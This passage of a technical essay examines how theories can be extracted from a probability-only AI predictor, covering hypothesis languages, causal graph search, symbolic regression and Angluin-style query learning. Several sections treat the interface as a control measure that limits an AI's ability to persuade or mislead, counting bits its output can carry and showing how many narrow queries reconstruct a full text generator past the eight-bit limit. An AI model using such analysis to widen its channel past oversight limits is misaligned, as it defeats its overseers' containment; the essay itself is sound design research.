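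The instrumentalist reply is stronger today than it was in 1997, because programs have become much better at proposing designs. Engineers could have a program generate millions of spaceship designs, submit each one to the oracle, and vary the designs that do best. The oracle can't design a ship by itself, as Deutsch says, but the oracle and the program together perhaps could, without anyone having to know why the best design works.

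This kind of search needs some sign of progress to follow, though, and an eight-bit answer can't go below 1/256. A design with a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving takeoff gets the same score as one with a one-in-a-million chance, so the program has no basis for choosing the better design. The program could request probabilities for smaller steps, such as whether the fuel pump will last ten seconds, but choosing useful steps takes some understanding of spaceships.

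The reply also assumes that the predictor is nearly perfect. Deutsch concedes that an oracle that only makes predictions might be almost as good as a theory for weather forecasting, but only if its forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are neither, so forecasters explain how they reached them, and the explanation helps people judge how much to trust the forecast. The Predictor would make errors too, and a doctor who sees a probability of 0.41 can't tell whether it comes from sound reasoning about the protein or from a mistake.

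Most instrumentalists never proposed to do without theories. Pearson's shorthand is something a person can write down and use. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose position is close to instrumentalism, regards explanation as a merely practical virtue, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he still thinks science aims to construct theories that correctly describe everything observable. Both men doubt that a theory has to reveal a hidden reality, but that doubt is no reason to accept an interface that never releases the theory.

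### Asking about theories directly

The other reply is that the Predictor can score theories as well as predict the results of experiments, which is all Deutsch's oracle can do. So each of the five losses has a partial remedy.

| What the oracle withholds | A statement that the Predictor could score | What the user must already have |
|---|---|---|
| A new hypothesis | "Gravity is the curvature of space and time" | The idea of curved space and time |
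| The right question to ask | "The explosion starts in the fuel pump" | A list of parts that could fail |
| A connection between facts | "One law governs falling stones and the Moon" | A suspicion that they are connected |
| A principle to use elsewhere | "This battery material works because of its layered structure" | A candidate principle |
| The faulty assumption | "A badly attached cable caused the early arrival times" | The thought of checking the cable |

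These theory questions help most with finding faults. Engineers know their ship's parts and can go through them one by one, and physicists could do the same with their timing equipment. The questions help least with discovery, because nobody can list ideas that no one has thought of yet. A user might start with a broad statement, such as "the cause is something living in the patient's gut", and narrow it down, but even that requires a rough idea of where to look.

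Another problem is that the score measures the probability that a statement is true, and a good theory may well be false. Deutsch notes that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one of them is false and probably both are, although each is the best explanation available in its field. A causal model counts as true only if every equation in it is right, so Newton's theory of gravity would score close to zero, just like the grass cure. A user could instead ask whether Newton's theory predicts the planets' positions to within some margin of error, and would get a high probability. But an elaborate enough system of circles upon circles, like those of ancient astronomy, could be equally accurate, so this score wouldn't favor the theory that explains more.

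A statement can't be more probable than one that follows from it, so making a theory vaguer can raise its score but never lower it. In the drug example, "the drug acts at least partly through the protein" scored 0.7, while the more informative "the drug acts only through the protein" scored 0.6. "The drug works somehow" would score higher still. Someone who always kept the highest-scoring statement would choose the one that explains least, so users have to judge for themselves how much a theory explains and weigh that against its probability.

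Deutsch would go further, because he rejects assigning probabilities to theories at all. One of his reasons is that a failed prediction could always be due to the apparatus, so logic alone never dictates how much confidence in the theory should fall. Defenders of the Predictor can reasonably reply that a system using Bayes' rule can treat "a cable is loose" as one more uncertain statement and divide the blame between the cable and the theory according to how plausible each fault was beforehand. But it can do this only if its model of the experiment includes the cable.

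His point about rejected theories is harder to answer. The statement that gravity is not due to the curvature of space and time doesn't explain why anything falls. Likewise, if a researcher submits every published theory of a disease to the Predictor and each scores below 0.01, the scores are good evidence that the field needs a new theory, but the researcher still has to think of one.

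## The case for stating theories in a restricted formal language

An AI that could write down its theories would spare the researcher from having to do so, but if it were free to write prose, it could also persuade or mislead. The compromise is to release theories only in a hypothesis language, a fixed set of expressions such as causal graphs, equations or programs. A computer can reject expressions that break the grammar, run the rest to get predictions, and score those predictions against data, which it can't do reliably with an essay. Formal proofs also qualify, although people may not understand a proof that a computer has checked.

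In an early essay, *AI Scientists*, Bengio proposed something close to this. One network would output only theories, sampling them one at a time according to their posterior probabilities, and another would answer questions. Bengio considered the first network safer, because people could use the second to plan by asking how to achieve some goal. A probability-only interface is based on the opposite ranking. He also suggested that designers might be able to restrict the theories to languages people understand, including natural language, scientific jargon, mathematics and code. The middle view allows only mathematics and code.

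### Causal graphs

Causal graphs have a very small grammar. The designers fix a list of variables, and a theory is a list of arrows between them that never forms a loop. For example, "Drug → protein, protein → symptom" is a complete theory. A computer could in principle find good theories by scoring every graph, but the number of graphs grows extremely fast as variables are added. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives counts of 25 for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Picking out one of the ten-variable graphs takes about 62 bits, roughly what eight of the Predictor's answers can carry.

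Scoring every graph is practical only for a few variables. *Causal Discovery in Astrophysics* (2024) studies how giant black holes and their galaxies grow together. Its exact search with seven variables takes a few hours, and adding two more would multiply the number of graphs by about a million.

For larger problems, a program has to sample graphs instead. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) does this with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural network that builds an object in small steps. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score. Here the object is a graph, each step adds one arrow, and the score is the graph's prior multiplied by the probability of the data if the graph is true. By Bayes' rule, the samples then follow the posterior. Bengio is a co-author, and LawZero's July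 2026 paper cites the method as an early implementation of training toward a posterior.

In the drug example, the three remaining graphs have posteriors of 0.6 (the chain), 0.3 (the by-product) and 0.1 (both routes). All three contain drug → protein, so suppose the network has already drawn that arrow.

- With probability 0.65 it adds protein → symptom, which gives the chain. It stops there 12 times in 13, and otherwise adds drug → symptom and ends with both routes.
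- With probability 0.35 it adds drug → symptom, which gives the by-product graph. It stops there 6 times in 7, and otherwise adds protein → symptom and again ends with both routes.

The chain therefore has probability 0.65 × 12/13 = 0.6, the by-product has probability 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.3, and the case with both routes has the remaining 0.1.

The network has to learn these step probabilities without being told the posteriors, since calculating a posterior means adding up the scores of all the graphs. It gets around this by comparing neighbours. If G′ is the graph G with one more arrow, training tries to make the two sides of this equation equal:

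score(G′) × P(G came just before G′) × P(stop at G) = score(G) × P(add the arrow) × P(stop at G′)

For the chain and both routes, this gives 0.1 × 1/2 × 12/13 = 0.6 × 1/13 × 1, or about 0.046 on each side. The 1/2 appears because either of the two arrows into the symptom could have been added last. The equation would still hold if every score were multiplied by a thousand, so the network needs only relative scores. These take little computation, because a new arrow changes the fit of only the variable it points to.

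Deleu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with five variables, where they could compute the exact posterior over all 29,281 graphs. The network's probabilities for individual arrows closely matched the exact ones. They also ran simulations with 20 and 50 variables.

Real data were harder. The researchers tested whether the network could recover a graph of 17 arrows, which biologists had inferred earlier, from measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells. They measured how often it ranked an arrow in that graph above one that was absent, so guessing would score 0.5. The GFlowNet scored 0.54, and none of the six other methods scored above 0.55. When the data included experiments that had disturbed particular proteins, the GFlowNet scored 0.70. An exact calculation scored 0.82, so the GFlowNet's sampling had lost some of the information in the data. The biologists' graph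 may be incomplete, which makes all these scores hard to interpret.

### From 50 variables to 1,000 genes

Later methods handle more variables. Hoang, Duong and Nguyen (2024), in *Scalable Variational Causal Discovery Unconstrained by Acyclicity*, give each variable a priority number and allow arrows only from lower numbers to higher ones, which makes loops impossible. Their program can draw a valid graph with thousands of variables in milliseconds. Drawing graphs that fit the data is much harder, and they tested this on at most 100 variables.

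In *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, Han, Vo and Brown (2025) scaled causal discovery to 521 genes, using experiments that altered the activity of particular genes. Their method assumes that a gene's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of its causes, plus noise, and that there is an experiment for every gene. Because so many graphs are possible, they summarize the posterior with an average graph and a separate probability for each of the 270,920 possible arrows.

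At this size, the output is again mostly a table of probabilities, which can be misleading about whole theories. In the drug example, the arrow from protein to symptom has probability 0.7 and the arrow from drug to symptom has probability 0.4. Someone who treated the arrows as independent would assign a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the graph in which nothing affects the symptom, but its posterior probability is almost zero.

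To avoid this problem, *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) lets the probability of one arrow depend on the others. In a test with ten variables, Zinage listed all the graphs equivalent to the true one, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could distinguish them. The method gave some probability to only 6% of these graphs on average, and a version with independent arrows gave probability to none. A user who asked such a system for its theories might never see the right one.

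*Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the largest Bayesian result here, an inferred graph over 1,000 genes. The earlier Bayesian methods it lists had been tested on at most 20 to 100 variables. The new method keeps the problem manageable by sending every effect through one of ten hidden "factors", which act as hubs between groups of genes. In cells treated with growth factors, it found up to 38% of the known links from growth factors to genes, against 20% for random graphs with equally many arrows. Nobody knows all the true links, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many of the other arrows were wrong. In simulations with 100 variables and nonlinear effects, they measured the F1 score, which is 1 when a graph has every true arrow and no false ones. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 when they specified which variables each experiment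 had disturbed, and from 0.17 to 0.55 when they didn't.

Even a correct graph doesn't show how strong an effect is or whether doubling a dose doubles the response. It can show a feedback loop, such as foxes reducing the rabbits they depend on, only by using separate variables for each point in time. It also can't express a relation that isn't causal. Bengio and colleagues point out that a causal model has to treat a mass in kilograms as the cause of the same mass in pounds, or the reverse, although neither causes the other. They expect to need a richer formalism eventually but leave it for later work.

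### Equations

An equation can state how strong each effect is, which a graph does not. Its grammar consists of variables, constants and a short list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and powers. Symbolic regression searches this language for a short formula that fits a set of data. A typical program starts with random formulas, tunes their constants, and repeatedly alters and combines the ones that fit best. It usually returns the most accurate formula it has found at each length, so the user can decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer formula.

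Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, is a standard test. In the table, *a* is the planet's distance as a multiple of the Earth's, and *T* is the length of its year in Earth years.

| Planet | *a* | T = *a* | T = *a*² | T = *a*^1.5 | Observed T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.150 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.52 | 2.32 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
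| Jupiter | 5.203 | 5.20 | 27.1 | 11.87 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 9.54 | 91.0 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

The third formula is almost exact, and it also works for a planet that Kepler didn't know about. Uranus is 19.19 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the formula gives it a year of about 84.1 Earth years. The actual figure is 84.0. A longer formula might match Jupiter's last digit, but the extra length would lower its prior.

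In *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) rediscovered Kepler's law from real measurements and used a theorem prover to check whether candidate formulas followed from known physics. This check helps reject formulas that fit the data by accident.

Symbolic regression can also extract a law from a neural network that has already learned it. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, planets and large moons, then searched for a formula that matched the forces the network had learned, and found Newton's law of gravitation. This is encouraging for getting theories out of a Predictor, but the researchers had built the network with a separate part for the force between each pair of bodies, so they knew which part to fit a formula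 to. Nobody would know how to divide up the network in advance for an unfamiliar theory.

Rediscovering a known formula is weaker evidence when a language model proposes it, because the model may remember it. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) therefore created *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems that are hard to solve from memory. The best system they tested found the right formula for 31.5% of them. Language models have improved a lot since then, so current systems probably do better.

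Equations don't show which quantity determines the other. T = *a*^1.5 can be rearranged into *a* = T^(2/3), and neither form shows whether the distance determines the length of the year or the other way round. A formula also doesn't show where it stops being true. This short version of Kepler's law leaves out the mass of the star, because every planet in the data orbits the same one. Around a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass, a planet at the Earth's distance would take two years to complete an orbit, but the formula gives one. Deutsch's complaint about formulas for planetary positions applies here too, since this one doesn't explain why planets move as they do.

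### Programs

A program follows the grammar of a programming language, usually with limits on length and running time. It can contain equations, arrows, ordered steps, rules with exceptions and more. Bengio and colleagues rely on this generality in their 2026 design, which treats each causal model as a program that takes a variable and returns the rule that sets its value. They argue that any known scientific model could be written this way.

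The difficulty is finding good programs among so many. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch showed that a language model could guide the search. A person writes an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate and gives it a score. The language model writes candidates, and the ones that score best go into the next prompt as examples to improve on. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a bad program gets a low score. One task was to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496. The output was a short program that constructs the set, so mathematicians could read how it worked. In a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in the code and used it to get a still better result.

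AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to whole programs of hundreds of lines. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969.

These programs are recipes for making something, though, not theories about the world. A search for theories needs an evaluator that compares predictions with observations. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes a search of this kind. On one task, the system wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US, and 14 of them were more accurate than the combined forecast that the US public health agency used. But a program can forecast well without containing anything a doctor would call an explanation.

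Statistical models are closer to what scientists mean by a theory. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024), a language model writes probabilistic programs. Each program describes how the data might have come about, using random draws for unknown quantities, which standard software then estimates. The language model uses the fitted program's errors to write a better one. The final program makes its assumptions explicit, so the user can dispute them.

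### The drug theory written out

In the language of graphs, the chain is simply "drug → protein → symptom". As a program in the language Python, it takes five lines:

```
def patient(drug, blocked=False):
    protein = drug and not blocked
    p_recovery = 0.8 if protein else 0.2
    recovers = random() < p_recovery
    return protein, recovers
```

The second line makes the protein active if the patient takes the drug and nothing blocks the protein. The third sets the probability of recovery, and the fourth draws a random number to decide whether this patient recovers. A researcher who runs the program for 1,000 treated patients will see about 800 recoveries, or about 200 if the protein is blocked.

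The graph and the program each answer questions that a table of recovery rates from the patient records leaves open.

| Question | Recovery rates | Graph | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many treated patients recover? | 80% | No number | 80% |
| Does the drug work through the protein? | Not settled | Yes | Yes |
| What if something blocks the protein? | No such patients | The drug stops helping | 20% recover |
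| What does half a dose do? | No such patients | No answer | No answer |

The last row is also informative, because anyone who reads the program can see that it represents the drug as either taken or not, and so doesn't cover doses. The Predictor would return a probability for the same question without indicating this gap.

However, the program describes only the chain, so it gives 20% for a blocked protein, while the Predictor's average is 41%. It is sensible to release all three theories with their probabilities and keep using the average for decisions.

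The program is also a much wider channel. Its roughly 175 characters take 1,400 bits as plain text, while picking one of the 25 graphs takes fewer than five. Much of that length does not affect the predictions. The machine can choose among different programs that express the same theory, and it can add comments, which are ordinary prose that the computer ignores. A strict interface would remove the comments and put every program into a standard form, with standard variable names.

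### Variables without names

With standard names, the second line of the program becomes "x3 = x1 and not x2". The program runs as before, but a biologist can no longer see that it is about a protein. The main objection to formal theories is that a computer doesn't need the words that people need to understand a theory.

In the drug example the problem is easy to fix, because every variable corresponds to something in the patient records and the interface can reuse the names from there. Variables that the system invents are much harder to name. Suppose a program calculates a number z for each patient from 200 blood measurements, and correctly predicts that 95% of those with a high z will recover and only 20% of the others. A doctor could use this exact theory to predict recovery, but couldn't learn from it that z tracks the gut bacterium that activates the drug.

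The search for short theories makes such variables more likely. Bengio and Hu note in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that defining a new concept saves bits if a theory uses it several times. Suppose an idea takes 40 bits to spell out and a theory needs it ten times. Spelling it out each time takes 400 bits, while defining it once and then using a five-bit name takes 40 + 10 × 5 = 90 bits. A prior that favours short theories therefore favours theories with new concepts. People coin words for the same reason, but they can explain them to one another.

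People can sometimes understand a variable from its role, without knowing what it is. When Gregor Mendel crossed peas, about three-quarters of the second generation were round and a quarter were wrinkled. He explained this by supposing that each plant inherits one hidden factor from each parent, and that a single "round" factor is enough to make a pea round. Nobody could observe these factors, but biologists could still reason with them. Mendel's theory needed very few hidden variables, though, and each had a simple role, which a number calculated from 200 blood measurements will not have.

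### Labels and what they cost

The usual reply is to label each variable in natural language. Gu and colleagues do a version of this for their ten hidden factors. They look up the genes connected to a factor in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do, and base the factor's label on the terms that come up unusually often. This works because biologists have already studied and named what many of the genes do. If a factor stood for a process that nobody had described, it would get the nearest familiar term, which might hide the discovery.

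In LawZero's design, each ordinary variable starts with a label, which is a statement in natural language, mathematics or code. This includes hidden variables, whose values nobody has observed. One might be "this patient's gut contains bacteria that activate the drug". Because observed and hidden variables use the same language, Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to carry the meanings of words over from statements it has seen to statements it hasn't. They add that a statement's wording isn't enough to fix its meaning, so the evidence as a whole has to do that. A causal graph of such statements would be readable, even if some of its variables were new.

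One drawback is that sentences bring back some of the freedom that the formal language removed. A label of 100 characters can carry up to 800 bits, far more than the graph it belongs to. An interface could allow only terms from a fixed catalogue, and with a million entries each label would take about 20 bits. But labels could then describe a new concept only by combining existing terms.

The evaluator also can't check the labels. If someone swapped "protein" and "gut bacterium" throughout the drug program, the program would make the same predictions and get the same score. A separate judge has to decide whether the labels fit, and if that judge is the Predictor, its answer depends on how well it handles ordinary language.

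In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current language models for the probability of a claim, and separately for the probabilities from which one could calculate it, as in the sum that gave 0.41 for the drug. When the problems were plain calculations with every number stated, the average gap between the two results was at most 0.055 in log-odds, or about one percentage point for a probability near 50%. When the evidence was in words such as "usually" and the claim combined several linked statements, the average gap reached 0.80 for the worst model, or about 19 points near 50%. Most of the models did well on simpler verbal questions, and some gaps on linked statements remained even when the problem stated every number, so words alone weren't the main problem. The two best models were fairly consistent overall, and the models tested lacked the training against inconsistency that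 LawZero plans for the Predictor. Still, the results suggest that a judge that handles plain calculations well may be less reliable when a label's fit depends on several linked statements.

Finally, some variables may have no adequate label. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that statements can't express. An interface that required labels would either withhold a theory based on such beliefs or release it with a label that was only roughly right.

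Researchers can check some labels without relying on any AI. If the label on z refers to a gut bacterium, biologists can measure the bacterium in new patients and see whether it rises and falls with z. They could then give the bacterium to patients who lack it and see whether the drug starts to work. This takes time and money, and is possible only when the label refers to something people already know how to measure.

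## Rebuilding a theory from many narrow questions

A user who has only the Predictor can still try to get a theory out of it by asking many questions and combining the answers. The eight-bit limit applies to each answer separately, so a long enough series of answers could carry a theory of any length. Whether this works in practice depends on how many questions a theory takes and how reliable the answers are.

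### Halving the candidates

Suppose a user has a list of N candidate theories, one of which is right, and every answer is yes or no. A series of k answers can come out in 2^k different ways. If two theories would produce the same answers throughout, the user can't distinguish them, so each theory needs a series of its own. That requires 2^k ≥ N, or

k ≥ log₂ N

Telling apart the 25 graphs of the drug, the protein and the symptom therefore takes at least five questions, since four allow only 16 different series of answers. For the roughly 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs on ten variables, the minimum is 62.

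To reach this minimum, the user has to rule out about half of the remaining candidates with each question. Submitting the 25 graphs one by one could take 24 questions, but the series in the table takes five. The series uses the posteriors from the drug example (0.6 for the chain, 0.3 for the by-product and 0.1 for both routes). The context of each query includes what the user has already accepted.

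| Statement submitted | Answer | User accepts it as | Graphs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow joins the drug and the protein | about 0 | false | 16 |
| An arrow runs from the drug to the protein | about 1 | true | 8 |
| The graph has exactly two arrows | 0.9 | true | 4 |
| An arrow joins the protein and the symptom | 0.67 | true | 2 |
| An arrow runs from the protein to the symptom | about 1 | true | 1 |

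The only graph left is the chain. Its posterior probability is the product of the probabilities of the five accepted answers: 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.6.

A theory with ten variables is not much harder to rebuild. Ten variables form 45 pairs. For each pair, a user can ask whether an arrow joins the two variables and, if so, which way it points. This takes at most 90 questions, compared with the minimum of 62.

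A user could ask even fewer questions if each answer carried more information than a yes or a no. For example, the user could describe a fair wheel with 256 numbered slots and ask for the probability of the statement "the wheel will stop at a number no higher than ten times the correct graph's position on my list". If the Predictor is certain that the fourth graph is correct, it has to answer 40/256, so a single answer picks out one graph of 25. The method fails when the Predictor is uncertain. If it is unsure whether the correct graph is the chain (fourth on the list), the by-product (12th) or both routes (20th), its answer is a weighted average, 80/256, which points to the eighth graph. Yes-or-no questions are slower but don't blend theories in this way.

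### Needles in haystacks

Users often can't achieve the minimum of log₂ N questions, because doing so requires a list of candidates and questions that split it evenly. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Dana Angluin (1988) studied learners who have to identify an unknown set and may ask only certain kinds of question. A membership query asks whether one case belongs to the set, much as an outcome question asks about one patient. An equivalence query asks whether a complete hypothesis is right. If it isn't, the learner also gets a counterexample, a case that the hypothesis gets wrong.

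Suppose there are 20 treatments for a disease, each of which a patient either receives or doesn't, and exactly one combination works. There are 2^20, or about a million, combinations, so a user whose questions each ruled out half of them would need 20 questions. But if the user can only ask whether a particular combination works, each "no" rules out just that one. Angluin proves that with n treatments a learner may need 2^n − 1 such questions, which is 1,048,575 for 20 treatments and roughly doubles with each extra treatment. Equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes an answer and receives a counterexample if it is wrong, don't help, because the counterexample may be the combination the learner just guessed.

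The Predictor can avoid this problem because it also answers theory questions. For example, asking it about the statement "The combination that works includes the first treatment" rules out half of the candidates, whether the answer is yes or no. If the Predictor has somehow learned which combination works, 20 such questions reveal it. Angluin's proof doesn't cover these questions because it allows the learner to submit only single cases and complete candidates. Angluin stresses that the result depends strongly on this restriction.

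LawZero's query language is much freer because it includes "not" and "and", which let a user combine several theories into one statement. But Bengio and colleagues limit the length of a query, and nobody could list two quintillion graphs in one statement. A useful question needs a short description that fits a good share of the candidates, such as "the first variable directly affects the second".

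Angluin also describes a method that always halves a finite list of candidates. For every case, the learner predicts whatever most of the remaining candidates predict, then submits all these predictions together as one hypothesis. Either all the predictions are right, or the learner gets a counterexample where the majority was wrong, which eliminates at least half of the candidates. With a trillion candidates, 40 rounds are enough. But the learner has to keep track of all trillion, which Angluin considers infeasible in most domains, and if the candidates are all possible programs, the list is infinite.

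### What counterexamples are worth

Some theories are easy to recover without such a list, as long as the learner gets counterexamples. Angluin gives a method for rules that name several combinations, each of which is enough by itself. Take the rule "patients recover if they get A and C, or if they get B, D and E". A learner who doesn't know the rule could find it like this:

1. The learner guesses that nobody recovers. The counterexample is a patient who got A, B and C and recovered.
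2. The learner asks what happens if this patient goes without one of the treatments. Without A or without C the patient doesn't recover, but without B the patient does. So A and C are enough.
3. The learner guesses "A and C". The next counterexample is a patient who got A, B, D and E. The same procedure shows that this patient didn't need A.
4. The learner guesses "A and C, or B, D and E", which is right.

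This took three guesses and seven questions about cases. Both numbers grow slowly with the size of the rule. For 40 treatments and a rule with 21 combinations, Angluin's method needs at most 22 guesses and 840 questions about cases. If the answer to a wrong guess is only "no", without a counterexample, some rules of this size take more than a million questions.

The Predictor gives the less helpful kind of answer, because it only assigns a wrong theory a low probability. But users can look for counterexamples themselves by comparing their theory's predictions with the Predictor's on random cases. If a theory is wrong in at least 1% of cases, 500 random cases will include a counterexample more than 99% of the time. This method can miss rare exceptions, though. Someone who guessed that no combination of the 20 treatments works would be wrong about only one combination in a million, so random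 testing would probably never reveal the mistake.

Users can also build a counterexample one treatment at a time. They first submit the statement "some combination that includes treatment 1 works, although my theory says it doesn't". If the answer is yes, they include treatment 1, and if not, they leave it out. They then move on to treatment 2. With 40 treatments, each counterexample takes 40 questions, so the rule with 21 combinations would take about 1,700 questions. That is still far below a million, although these statements may be harder for the Predictor to judge than questions about a single patient.

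Counterexamples can reveal hidden parts of a mechanism. In 1987 Angluin showed how to recover a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time, moves between a limited number of internal states, and outputs yes or no at the end. The learner sees only the final outputs. It treats two inputs as leading to the same state until it finds that adding the same symbols to both produces different outputs.

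The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* apply the method to an automaton that outputs yes when the number of b's in its input leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner starts by guessing a one-state machine that always outputs no, and it has found all four states after two counterexamples. For an automaton with 100 states and a two-symbol alphabet, and counterexamples up to 1,000 symbols long, the notes' limit works out to about 31,000 questions.

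A biologist could use the same approach to learn that a cell remembers earlier doses of a drug, without knowing what stores the memory. Questions about single inputs would not settle this. Any finite set of those answers is consistent with infinitely many of the languages that such machines can recognize, according to a lecture page from the University of Warsaw.

### Spelling out a theory

A user can get a theory that nobody has written down by asking about its text. Angluin's 1988 paper includes a simple case, in which a learner can recover an unknown pattern from yes-or-no answers alone. A pattern such as 122x5yyx3 stands for all the strings that result from replacing x and y with strings of digits. The learner asks about the pattern's length, then about each symbol in turn, and then about which of the variables are the same. For nine symbols this takes at most 136 questions, although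 there are more than a billion such patterns.

The same approach can supply a word the user is missing, such as the name of the gut bacterium in the drug example. The user could submit "the most important cause missing from my list is in the first half of this medical dictionary", and then keep dividing the correct half. With a million entries, 20 questions are enough to find the name. This weakens the objection that users never receive a hypothesis they haven't thought of, though it works only if the Predictor can judge such statements and the dictionary has a word for the cause.

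If the dictionary has no word for an idea, the user can ask for an explanation of it one token at a time. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process. With 50,000 possible tokens, 16 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the next one, because 2^16 is 65,536. A theory of 500 tokens, or about a page, takes 500 × 16 = 8,000 questions. Each question has to include the text so far, since the Predictor doesn't remember it.

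A short program takes fewer questions. The five-line Python version of the chain has about 175 characters. If each is one of 100 possible characters, identifying it takes seven questions, so the whole program takes about 1,225.

A computer program could ask all these questions automatically. The scaffold gets two extra estimates from the Predictor before it releases each answer, so 8,000 questions take 24,000 estimates, whereas a language model writes 500 tokens in 500 steps. But if each estimate took a hundredth of a second, the page would still be ready in four minutes.

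Specifying which text the questions are about is harder. If the user asked what a scientist will write in a forthcoming article, the answers would reflect what scientists believe. In 1870, such an article might have attributed Mercury's shifting orbit to an undiscovered planet, as some astronomers did. To get the Predictor's own best theory, the user could state in the context that everything in the article is true, or ask about the shortest correct program in a fixed language. These queries are less like the training data, so the answers may be less reliable.

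### LawZero's claim about next-token prediction

The main idea is already in Claim 4.9 of LawZero's July 2026 paper, where Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough Predictor retains, in principle, everything needed to recover a language model's predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To get the same probability for a given token from the Predictor, they take the beginning of a statement and construct a new statement that is true if any completion starting with that token is true.

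Suppose the beginning is "the author wrote: the drug activates the". Possible completions include "protein", "protein in the liver" and "protein within an hour". The new statement is true if the author wrote any completion that starts with "protein", so its probability is the probability that "protein" comes next. A query of limited length can't list all these completions, but a short statement such as "the next word is 'protein'" covers them all.

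This method works for records of what somebody wrote, because the author wrote only one of the completions. But several completions of a statement about the world can be true at once. For example, the drug may activate both a protein and an enzyme, so the probabilities of those completions can add up to more than 1. To recover a theory, the user therefore has to ask about one particular text, such as the article whose claims are all true.

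Bengio and colleagues make the claim for a different purpose, to show that the Predictor need not lose any of a language model's abilities. They reason that its training data contain the same text with extra labels. Their argument is informal, and they haven't tested whether current training methods are good enough. But if they are right, anyone with access to the probabilities can also generate text, only more slowly.

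That generator can draw each token using 16 questions instead of getting all 50,000 probabilities. It first gets the probability that the next token is in the first half of the vocabulary, then randomly picks the first half with that probability and the second half otherwise. It repeats this within the half it picked until one token is left, and this draws each token with the right probability.

Eight-bit answers make this less accurate. The lowest permitted answer is 1/256, even for a half that can't contain the next token. A program that took the answers literally could choose the wrong half about once in 256 questions, or 31 times in 8,000. It could avoid this by treating 1/256 as zero, or by always choosing the likelier half.

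### The likeliest word and the likeliest theory

Always choosing the likelier option need not lead to the likeliest theory, however. Suppose four theories remain about what activates the drug:

| Theory | Posterior |
|---|---|
| Bacteria in the gut activate it | 0.4 |
| Enzymes in the liver activate it | 0.2 |
| Enzymes in the blood activate it | 0.2 |
| Enzymes in the kidneys activate it | 0.2 |

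The first word is "Enzymes" with probability 0.6. A user who chooses it reaches a theory with a posterior of 0.2 and never sees the one with 0.4.

The solution is to keep track of several beginnings at once. A theory can't be more probable than its first words, so after finding the bacteria theory, which has a probability of 0.4, the user can drop every beginning with a lower probability. "Enzymes in the" still has 0.6, but each of its three continuations has only 0.2, so the search is over. Beginnings of the same length exclude each other and their probabilities add up to 1, so at most two of them can have a probability of 0.4 or more. In this case the search therefore takes at most about twice as many questions as following a single beginning.

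Rebuilding a theory is harder when it can be worded in many ways. If a thousand equally likely wordings share a posterior probability of 0.4, each has a probability of 0.0004, which is far below 1/256. A formal language with one standard form for each theory avoids this problem.

### How errors add up

One wrong answer can also lead the user in the wrong direction, and the chance that this never happens over 8,000 questions falls quickly as the error rate rises.

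| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that all 8,000 are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |

Rewording a query might help, but repeating it verbatim doesn't if the Predictor answers immediately, because its output depends only on the query. If the errors in three wordings were independent, taking the majority answer would reduce an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. The chance of a flawless page would rise to about 98%, but the page would take 24,000 questions.

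The user can also check each sentence before going on to the next by submitting it as a statement. If its probability is low, the user keeps the earlier sentences and redoes only that one, with new wordings. A sentence of 25 tokens takes 400 questions, so if 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, about two sentences in three come out right the first time.

Both methods work only if the errors change with the wording, and Potash found that some don't. Part of the test used three wordings of each question to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. For both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average gap between the model's direct answers and what its other answers implied was 0.26 in log-odds. Most of GLM's gaps varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Gemini's answers varied about as much, but many of its gaps remained in every wording.

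### How consistent the answers are

The answers also have to be consistent with each other. If a system gives 0.6 to "the next token is in the first half of the vocabulary" and 0.6 to "it is in the second half", the resulting text depends on which question the user asked. The Predictor's immediate answers may have this fault, and tests show that it is common in existing models.

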